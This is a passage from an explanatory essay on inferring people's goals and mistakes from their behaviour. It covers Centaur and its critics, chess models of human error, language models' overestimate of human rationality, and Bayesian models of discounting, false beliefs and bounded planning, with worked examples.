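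They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices in these texts. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The resulting model, Centaur, is in effect a behavioural clone of 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training data in increasingly fundamental ways. One retold a familiar spaceship task as a story about magic carpets. Another offered three options where the closest training experiment had two, and a third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. They compared Centaur with the specialised models that psychologists had developed for each kind of task and with Llama without the extra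 training. The table gives the log loss on each test.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

On familiar experiments, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. But people remain hard to predict. On the logic questions, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

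The comparison also favours Centaur in two ways. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everyone, so it couldn't adjust to an unusually cautious participant, whereas Centaur could infer that caution from the person's earlier choices. In the three-option test, the specialised model also used parameters fitted to a two-option experiment. Its loss of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 that guessing would give, which is stronger evidence that the specialised model transfers badly than that Centaur predicts well.

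Predicting someone's next choice is easier when all their previous choices are available. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur complete whole experiments using its own previous responses instead of a person's. In a task where people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, it scored an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. In a task that distinguishes planning ahead from repeating whatever worked last time, its simulated players showed the same range of strategies as real players, including mixtures of the two.

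Centaur can also help psychologists improve their own theories. In one experiment, people saw four expert ratings for each of two products and said which they preferred. Binz and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted less well than Centaur, so Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A weighted average of the two strategies, which is a simple, readable formula, fitted the choices in this small task as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. The formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

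### Does Centaur use the task or the person's habits?

People often repeat themselves, so a model can often predict their next choice from their earlier ones, without using information about the options. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such patterns in people's choices. In their tests, Centaur could outperform those models even when the text contained no task information.

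Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fits people best. When they deleted everything except the person's choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, although a model that followed the new instruction would have stopped matching those choices. Its predictions were always best with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

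Oh and Gobet repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the texts in stages, using eight of the models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing. Without the instructions, retention was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what people had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", it fell to −0.12. With only the history of choices left, it was −0.26.

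These models clearly depended on the content of most experiments, so Xie and Zhu's shortcut can't be the whole explanation. But scores below zero also suggest that the altered texts distorted the models' predictions. A model trained only on complete records may predict poorly when given a phrase like "a shape", so some of the loss could come from strange wording rather than missing information. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur, which may behave somewhat differently.

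On familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered. Models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, and the eight that Oh and Gobet compared most closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537. Their results on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101 are more worrying. The losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and only three of all fourteen models did better than the best ordinary language model, which scored 0.869 with no training on psychology experiments. For most of these models, much of what looked like knowledge of people was therefore specific to particular experiments.

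Larger models seem to transfer better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Centaur was closer to human behaviour than its base model on Psych-201 tasks it hadn't seen, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small.

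### Prediction without a theory

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Bowers's team got it to recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and to give reaction times of one millisecond. Many human errors come from limited memory and attention, so a model without those limits has to learn their effects from examples, and may miss them in situations the examples don't cover.

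Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour but not the cognition behind it. Any serious theory of the mind rules out some behaviour, such as memories growing easier to recall as time passes, or people repeating actions that bring no reward. They argue that Centaur could learn to predict creatures that worked this way just as readily as it learned to predict people.

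*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, denies that Centaur handles many kinds of task. The team imagines a demon that can write a perfect description of any task, including the procedure used to carry it out. People do different things in a memory experiment and when choosing gambles, but Centaur always reads a text and predicts how it continues. The demon would therefore find all 12,720 possible pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments identical. This conclusion follows mostly from including the procedure in the definition of a task. The argument is relevant to whether Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and Orr and colleagues say that one can accept it and still celebrate Centaur's predictions.

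Experiments with other language models support the critics on this point. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a description of the planning task without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the differences weren't statistically significant. If quite different systems predict the same choices equally well, we can't tell from the predictions which of them, if any, works like a person.

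Oh and Gobet propose a more modest role for such models. They say their models can estimate the "noise ceiling", the best score any model could reach given how randomly people behave, but are not theories of cognition. If a psychologist's theory scores well below the ceiling, it is missing something systematic in people's behaviour. For familiar experiments, their models may already be close to the ceiling, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain, but Oh and Gobet caution that a better training method might bring further gains.

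### Predicting how programmers read code

Centaur was trained mostly on simple laboratory tasks, but it has also been tested on skilled work. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine published studies in which programmers read short pieces of code and answered questions, such as what the code would output. Centaur's average loss was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, and Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies. There was no specialised model to compare it with.

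When Lehmen and colleagues removed the programmer's earlier answers from the text, Centaur's lead over Llama grew from an effect size of 0.17 to 0.43, so in this setting Llama relied more on habits than Centaur did. But part of Centaur's lead had little to do with understanding programmers. It stayed well ahead even when the text contained no useful information, probably because it had learned that participants in experiments often answer with a single character.

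Three of the studies used "atoms of confusion", small code patterns known to mislead readers. Centaur did better than Llama in one, about the same in another and slightly worse in the third, and Llama made better use of the code itself in all three. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that such patterns involve mental processes that Centaur's training data barely cover. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that a model can get better at predicting people overall without getting better at predicting the mistakes they make on misleading problems.

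### Chess, where a computer can mark the errors

Chess is one of the few complex activities in which researchers can measure mistakes without asking what the player wanted. Nearly everyone plays to win, and computers judge moves far better than people can.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used endgames with so few pieces left that computers have solved them completely. A blunder is then a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared three kinds of information for predicting blunders: the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. One of their measures of difficulty was

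blunder potential = number of legal moves that are blunders / number of legal moves.

If 15 of a player's 20 legal moves would turn a draw into a loss, the position's blunder potential is 0.75, the probability that a random legal move is a blunder. Difficulty, measured this way, predicted blunders much better than skill or time did. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, so a model that treats skill as a general reduction in noise can wrongly predict the opposite.

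In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players of similar strength. The networks predicted the move correctly about half the time and did best on players near the skill level they were trained on. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, matched the human move about 40% of the time at best. A typical position has dozens of legal moves, often including several sensible ones, so predicting half of the moves people play is much harder than predicting half of their choices between two gambles.

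The same team trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake. It was right about 70% of the time on a set where half the moves were mistakes. This is well above chance, but the network still missed many mistakes, even in a game where every mistake can be labelled for training.

Later models improved modestly on Maia. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, and raised the share of matched moves by about two percentage points. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also learns how long people think and when they resign, and matches somewhat more than half of human moves. Allie searches ahead for longer in positions where people would think longer. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average.

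A model that always chooses the most likely move can match human moves well and still play unlike a human, because it leaves out the scattered blunders that humans make. This happened with the chess networks that outplayed the players they learned from.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

An assistant built on a language model may have to predict its user's choices without any training on them. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to simulate or predict human choices from choices13k. The models' answers were closer to what someone maximising average winnings would do than to what people did. Such a model would predict too often that someone offered the $4 will gamble.

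Liu and colleagues also had the models infer people's preferences from their choices. The models' inferences closely matched those of human judges, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. The models had apparently learned how people interpret each other, which differs from how people behave. This is a serious flaw for inferring goals, since a system that underestimates how often people make mistakes will treat some mistakes as preferences.

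Those models are now old, but later evidence suggests the tendency persists. A 2026 study by Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason. The further training nearly always made a model worse at predicting people. The effect sizes were small, at 0.11 for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning, but the gap has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

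Trained models could be less like people without being too rational. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the difference, because it would have left their top guesses as accurate as before, and those guesses became less accurate. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in reasoning tasks, and suggest that base models learn human biases from text and lose them when developers reward correct answers. Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, didn't help, and changed the effect size by at most 0.02 in either direction.

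### Predicting a choice and judging it

A system that could predict every choice would still need some way to score the options before it could tell which choices were errors. In chess, an engine provides the scores. Let π(a|s) be the predicted probability that a player makes move a in position s, let Q(s,a) be the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move, and let V(s) be the chance after the best move. Then

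expected loss = Σ π(a|s) · [V(s) − Q(s,a)],

summed over the legal moves. Suppose a model predicts three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the engine gives them winning chances of 60%, 55% and 30%. The player can expect to lose 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points, mostly because of the third move. A better prediction of the moves makes this estimate more accurate, but only the engine can say that the third move is the bad one.

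No such engine exists for gambles, so, as with the commuter's two routes, an accurate prediction doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Suppose a network correctly predicts that a person will take the certain $4 60% of the time and the gamble 40% of the time. If they care only about average winnings, taking the $4 is the mistake, and it costs them $1 each time, or an average of 60 cents across all their choices. If they dislike risk so much that the gamble is worth only $3.50 to them, gambling is the mistake, and it costs them an average of 20 cents across all their choices.

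People's choices may be predictable without data on what each choice was worth to them. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained networks to predict simulated choosers, who learned by trial and error which of four options paid best as the rewards kept changing. One network, given both the choices and the rewards, typically assigned the next choice a probability of about 68%. A version given only the choices, and so no information about which had paid off, typically assigned it 62%. Random guessing would give 25%.

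## Which assumptions about human planning make goals recoverable?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows people to make any kind of mistake. If an engineer specifies in advance what form the mistakes take, behaviour can reveal goals again, because this rules out most of the planners that made the goals ambiguous. Researchers have tried assuming that people are impatient, that they have false beliefs, that they plan only a few steps ahead, or that they economise on thinking. Each assumption lets a learner infer a goal from behaviour that fails to achieve it, but none of these assumptions can be inferred from the behaviour alone.

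### From an impossible inference to a Bayesian one

A stated mistake model fixes in advance how probable each planner is. It gives zero to the minimiser, the creature of habit and everything else outside a small family of planners, and it describes each member of the family with a few numbers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, then apply Bayes' rule to goals and mistakes together:

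P(R, b, Y, k, β | a₁…a_T) ∝ P(a₁…a_T | R, b, Y, k, β) · P(R, b, Y, k, β).

The left-hand side is the probability of a complete description of the person, given that the learner has seen actions a₁ to a_T. R is the reward function, b is what the person believes about the world, Y is the type of bias, k is its strength, and β is how reliably the person picks the option that seems best. The first factor on the right is the probability that a person who fits the description would take those actions, which the learner finds by simulating their planning. The last factor is the prior, the probability of the description before any observations. Summing over every variable except R gives the probability of each goal.

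Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every departure from the person's goals as random noise may predict the smoking well but wrongly attribute to the person a preference for smoking. A model that includes temptation allows for both explanations, that the person values smoking or that they give in to temptation despite wanting to quit.

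### A doughnut on the way to lunch

The best-studied bias of this kind is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A reward worth u, available after a delay of d, feels worth

u / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. Say that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps from the person's office and the café is one step further along the same street.

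| Where the person decides | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the office (delays of 3 and 4) | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| At the shop door (delays of 0 and 1) | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

The person sets out for the café but buys the doughnut. A person who discounted by a fixed percentage per step would never switch, because walking three steps would raise both values in the same proportion.

A learner that sees only the choice at the shop door, and assumes the person chooses optimally, infers that the doughnut is worth more to them than the meal. If it then orders lunch for this person, it orders doughnuts. Seeing the earlier choice as well doesn't fix this, because no fixed pair of values makes both choices optimal. If the learner allows for random noise, the best fit is that the two lunches are worth the same and the person picks between them at random.

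A learner that knows the formula and k = 1 can use both choices to estimate how much the person values the meal relative to the doughnut. Buying the doughnut at the door implies that the meal is worth less than twice as much, while choosing the café when at the office implies that it is worth more than 1.25 times as much. The true ratio, 1.67, lies between these limits.

When the person's choices are noisy, two observations are weak evidence. If β is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives this person a 62% chance of choosing the café at the office and a 73% chance of choosing the doughnut at the door, so the chance of both is about 46%. Under the coin-tossing explanation, it is 25%. One lunch favours the discounting explanation by a factor of only 1.8. Ten identical lunches favour it by a factor of about 400, because a coin-tosser would be unlikely to reverse in the same direction every day.

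If the learner doesn't know k, the two choices show that the meal is worth more than the doughnut, but not by how much. Even if the meal were worth fifty times as much, someone impatient enough would still choose the doughnut at the shop door. The learner could work out the ratio if it could move the café and find the distances at which the person is indifferent between the two lunches. At the shop door, the person is indifferent when the café is two-thirds of a step beyond the shop, and at the office, when it is two and two-thirds steps beyond the shop. Only k = 1 and a meal worth 1.67 times as much as the doughnut fit both distances. So within this family of planners, the person's behaviour determines both the bias and the relative value of the two lunches.

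Only the assumption about form excludes the minimiser, because the minimiser would be torn at the same distances. The model also treats u as the goal and the discounting as the flaw, so it counts the person's preferences at the office, rather than those at the door, as the true ones. This is a normative assumption that Bernheim and Rangel's framework leaves open.

### Planners who foresee their own temptation

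A person's plan depends on what they expect to do later, as well as on the discounting formula. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who expect their future selves to value things as they do now, from sophisticated planners, who know they will be tempted.

Suppose a back street also reaches the café, in five steps and without passing the doughnut shop. From the office, a meal by this route is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67. The naive planner expects 2 from the direct route, so they take it and end up with a doughnut. The sophisticated planner knows that the direct route leads to a doughnut, worth 1.5 from the office, so they take the back street. Their longer walk to the same café would be hard to explain if a learner assumed optimal choice.

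If there is no back street, both types walk down the street and buy the doughnut. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes a similar two-period case in which both types make the same poor choice for different reasons. A learner can infer a person's type only from situations where foresight would change what they do.

Evans and colleagues tested their model on short routes through a small grid of restaurants. In one test, the person chose the doughnut shop in two episodes out of three. A model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the other episode to noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the vegetarian café. This probability depends partly on the prior, and it rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise.

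Of 50 people shown the same three episodes as the model, 54% said that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they account for temptation.

In another experiment, participants explained single routes without being told what the person taking them knew. The model's three most plausible explanations of each route matched the participants', and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. In a further experiment, 120 people first saw the person go to the café twice and learned that the person knew all the facts. They then gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. A Bayesian learner should do the same, because the background information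 made the other explanations less likely.

The walkers were drawings with no real preferences, so agreement between the model and human judges doesn't show that either is right. People also tend to expect others to be rational, so their judgments are a doubtful standard for a model of irrationality. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

The same approach handles procrastination. In a post included in Shah's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so an hour of tedious work feels half as bad if it happens tomorrow, and she puts it off until the last day. They compared two learners. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from noise, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second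 allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned that a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the first learner's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because it could only explain the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour.

Steinhardt and Evans fixed in advance how burdensome the work was and made it the same every day. If Alice's other commitments vary, a perfectly rational Alice might wait for a free afternoon and not get one until the deadline. A learner that observed only her finishing time would need some information about her schedule to distinguish her from an Alice who procrastinates.

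Even where the hyperbolic formula fits, it may not describe impatience. Imagine a perfectly patient person who estimates future pleasures by imagining them, with errors whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. Let the variance of the errors be n·d, let v be the variance of options' true values, and suppose that options are worth zero on average. The best estimate then shrinks whatever the person imagined towards zero:

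estimate = imagined value × v/(v + n·d) = imagined value / (1 + (n/v)·d).

This is hyperbolic discounting with k = n/v. On average, this patient person behaves like the impatient one and has the same values for the doughnut and the meal, so a learner that mistook one for the other would still recover the right goal. But the two would need different help. A vivid, accurate description of the meal would get the patient person to the café, whereas the impatient one already knows how good the meal is and may need to take the back street.

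### People who are wrong about the world

A person may walk to a café because they don't know it has closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner that assumes the person has full knowledge would have to infer some goal other than visiting the café, such as going for a walk. Evans and colleagues let the learner infer beliefs as well as goals. In one of their examples, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is shut, and eats at the vegetarian café. The person may have been avoiding the doughnut shop, or they may have wanted noodles and thought the noodle shop was open. The route fits both explanations, so the learner's estimate of how much the person likes noodles depends on what it infers they knew.

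This ambiguity makes false beliefs harder to use than a fixed bias. Some belief can explain almost any choice, and each possible belief gives the learner another hypothesis about the person to consider. Some later work states the general problem but solves a simpler version. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and history of beliefs from their actions, but then assumes that the person's beliefs are always true.

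In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) consider people who are wrong about what their own actions do. For example, a driver might skid on an icy road after braking in a way that would be sensible on a road with more grip. They assume that people choose almost optimally given their beliefs about how the world works, and their algorithm searches for the beliefs under which the observed actions make the most sense.

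The learner avoids the impossibility theorem by starting with demonstrations of tasks whose goals are given. If someone is clearly trying to land a spacecraft between two flags but keeps crashing, the learner can infer something about the person's beliefs from the crashes. It then uses these beliefs to work out the person's goals in new tasks.

One known task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs about the controls, because whichever button they press, they could believe that every button takes the craft straight to the flags. A second task with flags somewhere else rules out that belief, because the same button can't lead to both places. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's beliefs are close to the truth, which helped when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

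In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a computer game with awkward thrusters. The learner used each person's unassisted play to infer what they expected their commands to do, then adjusted the commands to produce that effect. For example, if a player thinks a burst of the engine will slow the craft by 4 metres a second, but it really slows it by 2, the learner fires the engine for twice as long. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average of 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

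I think the experiment is better evidence that the method is useful than that its account of players' beliefs is correct. The method inferred that players believed the game ran more slowly than it did, and its assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. A player who understood the physics but reacted too slowly would probably have welcomed the lower speed too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know how something works may plan with a simplified model of it because the full one is too hard to compute.

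The beliefs were also simple, with at most seven numbers to infer in the continuous tasks, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong answers. In a simulated grid world, a method that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they connect with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their own algorithm usually did poorly too when it wasn't given the rewards. This limits the method to people whose goals are already known in some tasks, and it assumes that they hold the same beliefs in the others.

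### People who plan only so far ahead

A beginner at chess may take a pawn and lose a rook three moves later. The beginner wanted to win and knew the rules, but didn't look far enough ahead. The simplest model of this mistake assumes that the person plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything beyond that. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulates such a person, who walks straight to the nearest reward without ever seeing the larger one further away. The paper then examines whether a learner could discover such planners for itself. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* groups a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, with the work on discounting. The workshop paper applied the same Bayesian approach to people with limited computation.

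A fixed planning horizon explains too little, because people who can't plan all the way to a goal still make progress by heading for something promising and then planning again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this behaviour. The simulated person considers possible situations until a search budget runs out, carries out the most promising partial plan found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The budget is drawn at random each time, but very long searches are rare.

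In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. They use their only key on the first door and get stuck, because they needed to collect two other keys first. This move would be inexplicable from a perfect planner who wanted the gem, but it is a natural mistake for someone who does only limited planning before opening the nearer door. A learner that allows for limited planning can therefore work out that the person wanted the blue gem, even though they will never reach it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this ability as necessary for any system that helps people, since it mustn't take a failure as evidence that the person never wanted to succeed.

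Eight people watched ten routes through the maze and judged which gem each walker wanted. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new learner's and 0.51 with those of a learner that used IRL and Boltzmann rationality. One large difference between people and the Boltzmann learner came when a walker turned back to fetch a second key. People took this as a sign of a new plan, but under a model with random noise in each action, it is fairly normal for people to undo what they have just done.

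The gain in accuracy was less clear. On simulated routes through the maze, the new learner identified the right gem 74% of the time after a quarter of the route, against 44% for the Boltzmann learner. After three-quarters of the route, the Boltzmann learner was ahead, at 80% against 74%. Each learner had an unfair advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the Boltzmann learner the routes in advance to save computation, and they used the new learner's own model of planning to generate the imperfect routes. Five people then did two of the tasks. The new learner identified their goal correctly 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building game, which had five.

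These short lists of goals make the problem much easier. In the maze, the learner only had to consider people who wanted a red, blue or yellow gem, never someone who wanted to waste keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people can pursue endlessly many goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) continues their work by having the learner propose goals as it watches. In the word game, when someone puts the block "i" on the block "n", the learner proposes the word "pink" and then checks whether later moves fit a plan to spell it. The learner still models each person as a planner with limited computation and Boltzmann noise.

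### Inferring how hard someone thought

Boltzmann rationality, unlike models of limited planning, ignores how hard an option is to find. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on how good the choice is, so two equally good options are equally likely even if one takes a second to find and the other an hour. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a person who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but takes the blue one when reaching the orange star requires a harder search. Neither route is longer than before, so a Boltzmann learner can't explain the change, but a learner that accounts for the person's planning limits can infer that they still prefer orange and would welcome a hint.

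Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of thinking as a hidden number to infer along with the goal. For each choice, the learner averages over the possible budgets:

P(choice) = Σ P(budget) · P(choice | reward function, budget).

This could be very slow to calculate, since the learner must simulate the person's thinking at every budget. But many planning methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point, so simulating 20 steps also gives the answers after one step, two steps and so on, without extra computation.

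In a maze with five exits of unknown value, the method predicted 44% of simulated walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the walkers' search budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors came from wrong estimates of the exits' values. So even when the walkers planned exactly as the method assumed, it was easier to infer how far they looked ahead than what they wanted.

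With real people, the advantage in prediction was small. The method correctly predicted 44.2% of human chess moves, compared with 43.8% for a rival method and 42.1% for plain imitation. In a game where people describe a colour so that a partner can pick it out from three, it did no better overall than a Boltzmann model. Stronger chess players and players with more time on the clock had larger inferred search budgets, which suggests that the budgets measure something real. But the chess study assumed that everyone wanted to win, and in the colour study each speaker's target colour was already known, so neither shows that budgets help a learner discover an unknown human goal.

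### Thinking as a cost

A search budget raises the question of why someone thinks for as long as they do. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed the idea that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. In its simplest form, a person picks the way of thinking that maximises

expected reward of the resulting choice − cost of the thinking.

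This is more restrictive than a free budget, because the amount of thought must respond to the stakes. Suppose a customer sees a one-in-five chance that checking another energy supplier will save them £50. Checking is worth £10 to them on average, so if they check, the effort must cost them less than £10. If they don't check when the possible saving is only £5, the effort must cost them more than £1. A learner given this range won't infer that a customer who overpays by £4 prefers their current supplier.

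The assumption that the customer did as well as possible, given the time and effort thinking takes, suits a system meant to outperform people because we can use it to identify where there is room for improvement. A computer can compare a hundred tariffs with very little computation, so it can pursue the same goal further without treating the customer as irrational.

The weakness of resource rationality is that the modeller has to specify the penalty for thinking and the ways of thinking that a person can choose between. With enough freedom over both, the modeller can explain any choice as too much trouble to improve. The theory can even reproduce the standard assumption: if the penalty for a policy is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from random choice, divided by β, then the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty is exactly the Boltzmann one. Working out how long to think also takes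 thought, so people can't be resource-rational at every level.

Jacob and colleagues object that earlier models of planning with limited resources make strong assumptions about how people plan, which limits their use on real data. Their method omits the penalty for computation and infers people's computational budgets directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues borrow only the general principle that planning resources are limited, by making searches that take more computation less likely.

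### Choosing between the assumptions

Each of these models can account for the purchase of the doughnut, and they disagree about what the purchase reveals.

| What the learner assumes about the person | What buying the doughnut shows about the meal |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | It is worth less than the doughnut |
| Discounts with k = 1 | It is worth less than twice as much as the doughnut |
| Can't see as far as the café | Nothing |
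| Believes that the café is closed | Nothing |

A learner can include all four in its prior and use further observations to choose between them, as Evans and colleagues do with several kinds of planner. This works when the four predict different choices in other situations and one of them is roughly right. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* says that any handwritten model of mistakes will be wrong in some respects, but expresses hope that the result may still be good enough. Shah's post also lists two less developed kinds of assumption, which draw on more than the form of the planner.

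One assumption concerns the planner's internal structure. Two planners may produce the same behaviour through different processes. A person acting from habit doesn't compare the doughnut with the meal, whereas a person who discounts the future does, and a brain scan could in principle show whether someone made the comparison. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on the mental processes behind it, which a learner that sees only a video can't observe.

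Examining a person's brain doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because reversed goals can fit the brain as well as they fit behaviour. Ruling them out requires a theory of which quantity in the brain counts as wanting something. A commenter on Shah's post proposes developing a psychological and philosophical account of what values are before trying to infer anyone's. Another suggests that people understand each other by running a kind of simulation on similar brains, and have more trouble with people whose minds work differently. If so, people's shared assumptions are partly built into their brains, and a computer would need to get them from somewhere else.

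The other proposal is to assume that people's words and actions should mostly point to the same goals, with rules for the cases where they don't. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether someone who buys a doughnut prefers doughnuts or prefers the meal and was tempted. The purchase has a probability of 95% in the first case and 60% in the second, which leaves a 39% chance that they prefer the meal. The person then says they would rather have had the meal. If 90% of people who prefer the meal would say this, but only 30% of people who prefer doughnuts would, the chance rises to 65%. If 80% of people who prefer doughnuts would also say it, because it sounds healthier, the chance rises only to 42%.

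The learner needs to model both how people misreport their wishes and how they fail to act on them. Shah wrote in 2018 that he knew of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between what people say and what they do, though he was optimistic about the idea. He pointed to *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, which suggests rules for combining speech and action but doesn't test them on real problems.

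## Can a learner discover people's biases from data?

An engineer who writes a mistake model by hand has to know which biases people have. Suppose a student misses a deadline because they misjudged how long an essay would take, but the engineer has assumed that students are impatient. The system may then infer that this student enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Shah and three colleagues at Berkeley, tests whether a neural network can instead learn the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, from behaviour, including its biases. In simulations, this usually worked better than assuming the wrong planner, but only when other assumptions were added. The version that predicted behaviour best learned almost nothing about the goals behind it.

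### Three assumptions in place of a stated bias

The network takes a map of the surroundings and a reward function, and produces a policy. Training compares this policy with the demonstrator's, using the same log loss as cloning. Adjusting the network's parameters while the reward function stays fixed teaches the network how the demonstrator plans. If the parameters are fixed instead, the learner can adjust the reward function to find the goal that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. A learner that knows neither the planner nor the reward function can adjust both at once, but then the impossibility theorem applies, because many wrong pairs fit the behaviour as well as the right one.

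Shah and colleagues use three assumptions to exclude the wrong pairs:

- The demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal.
- The learner knows the demonstrator's goals in some of the tasks.

Every version they propose assumes a common planner, which in practice means using one network for thousands of tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define planning "in the same way", since a rule with a separate response for every situation is technically a single planner. He relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. Assuming a common planner is a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. It also isn't enough, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome still plans the same way in every task. Each version therefore also assumes either known goals or near-optimal planning.

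### Two ways to train the planner

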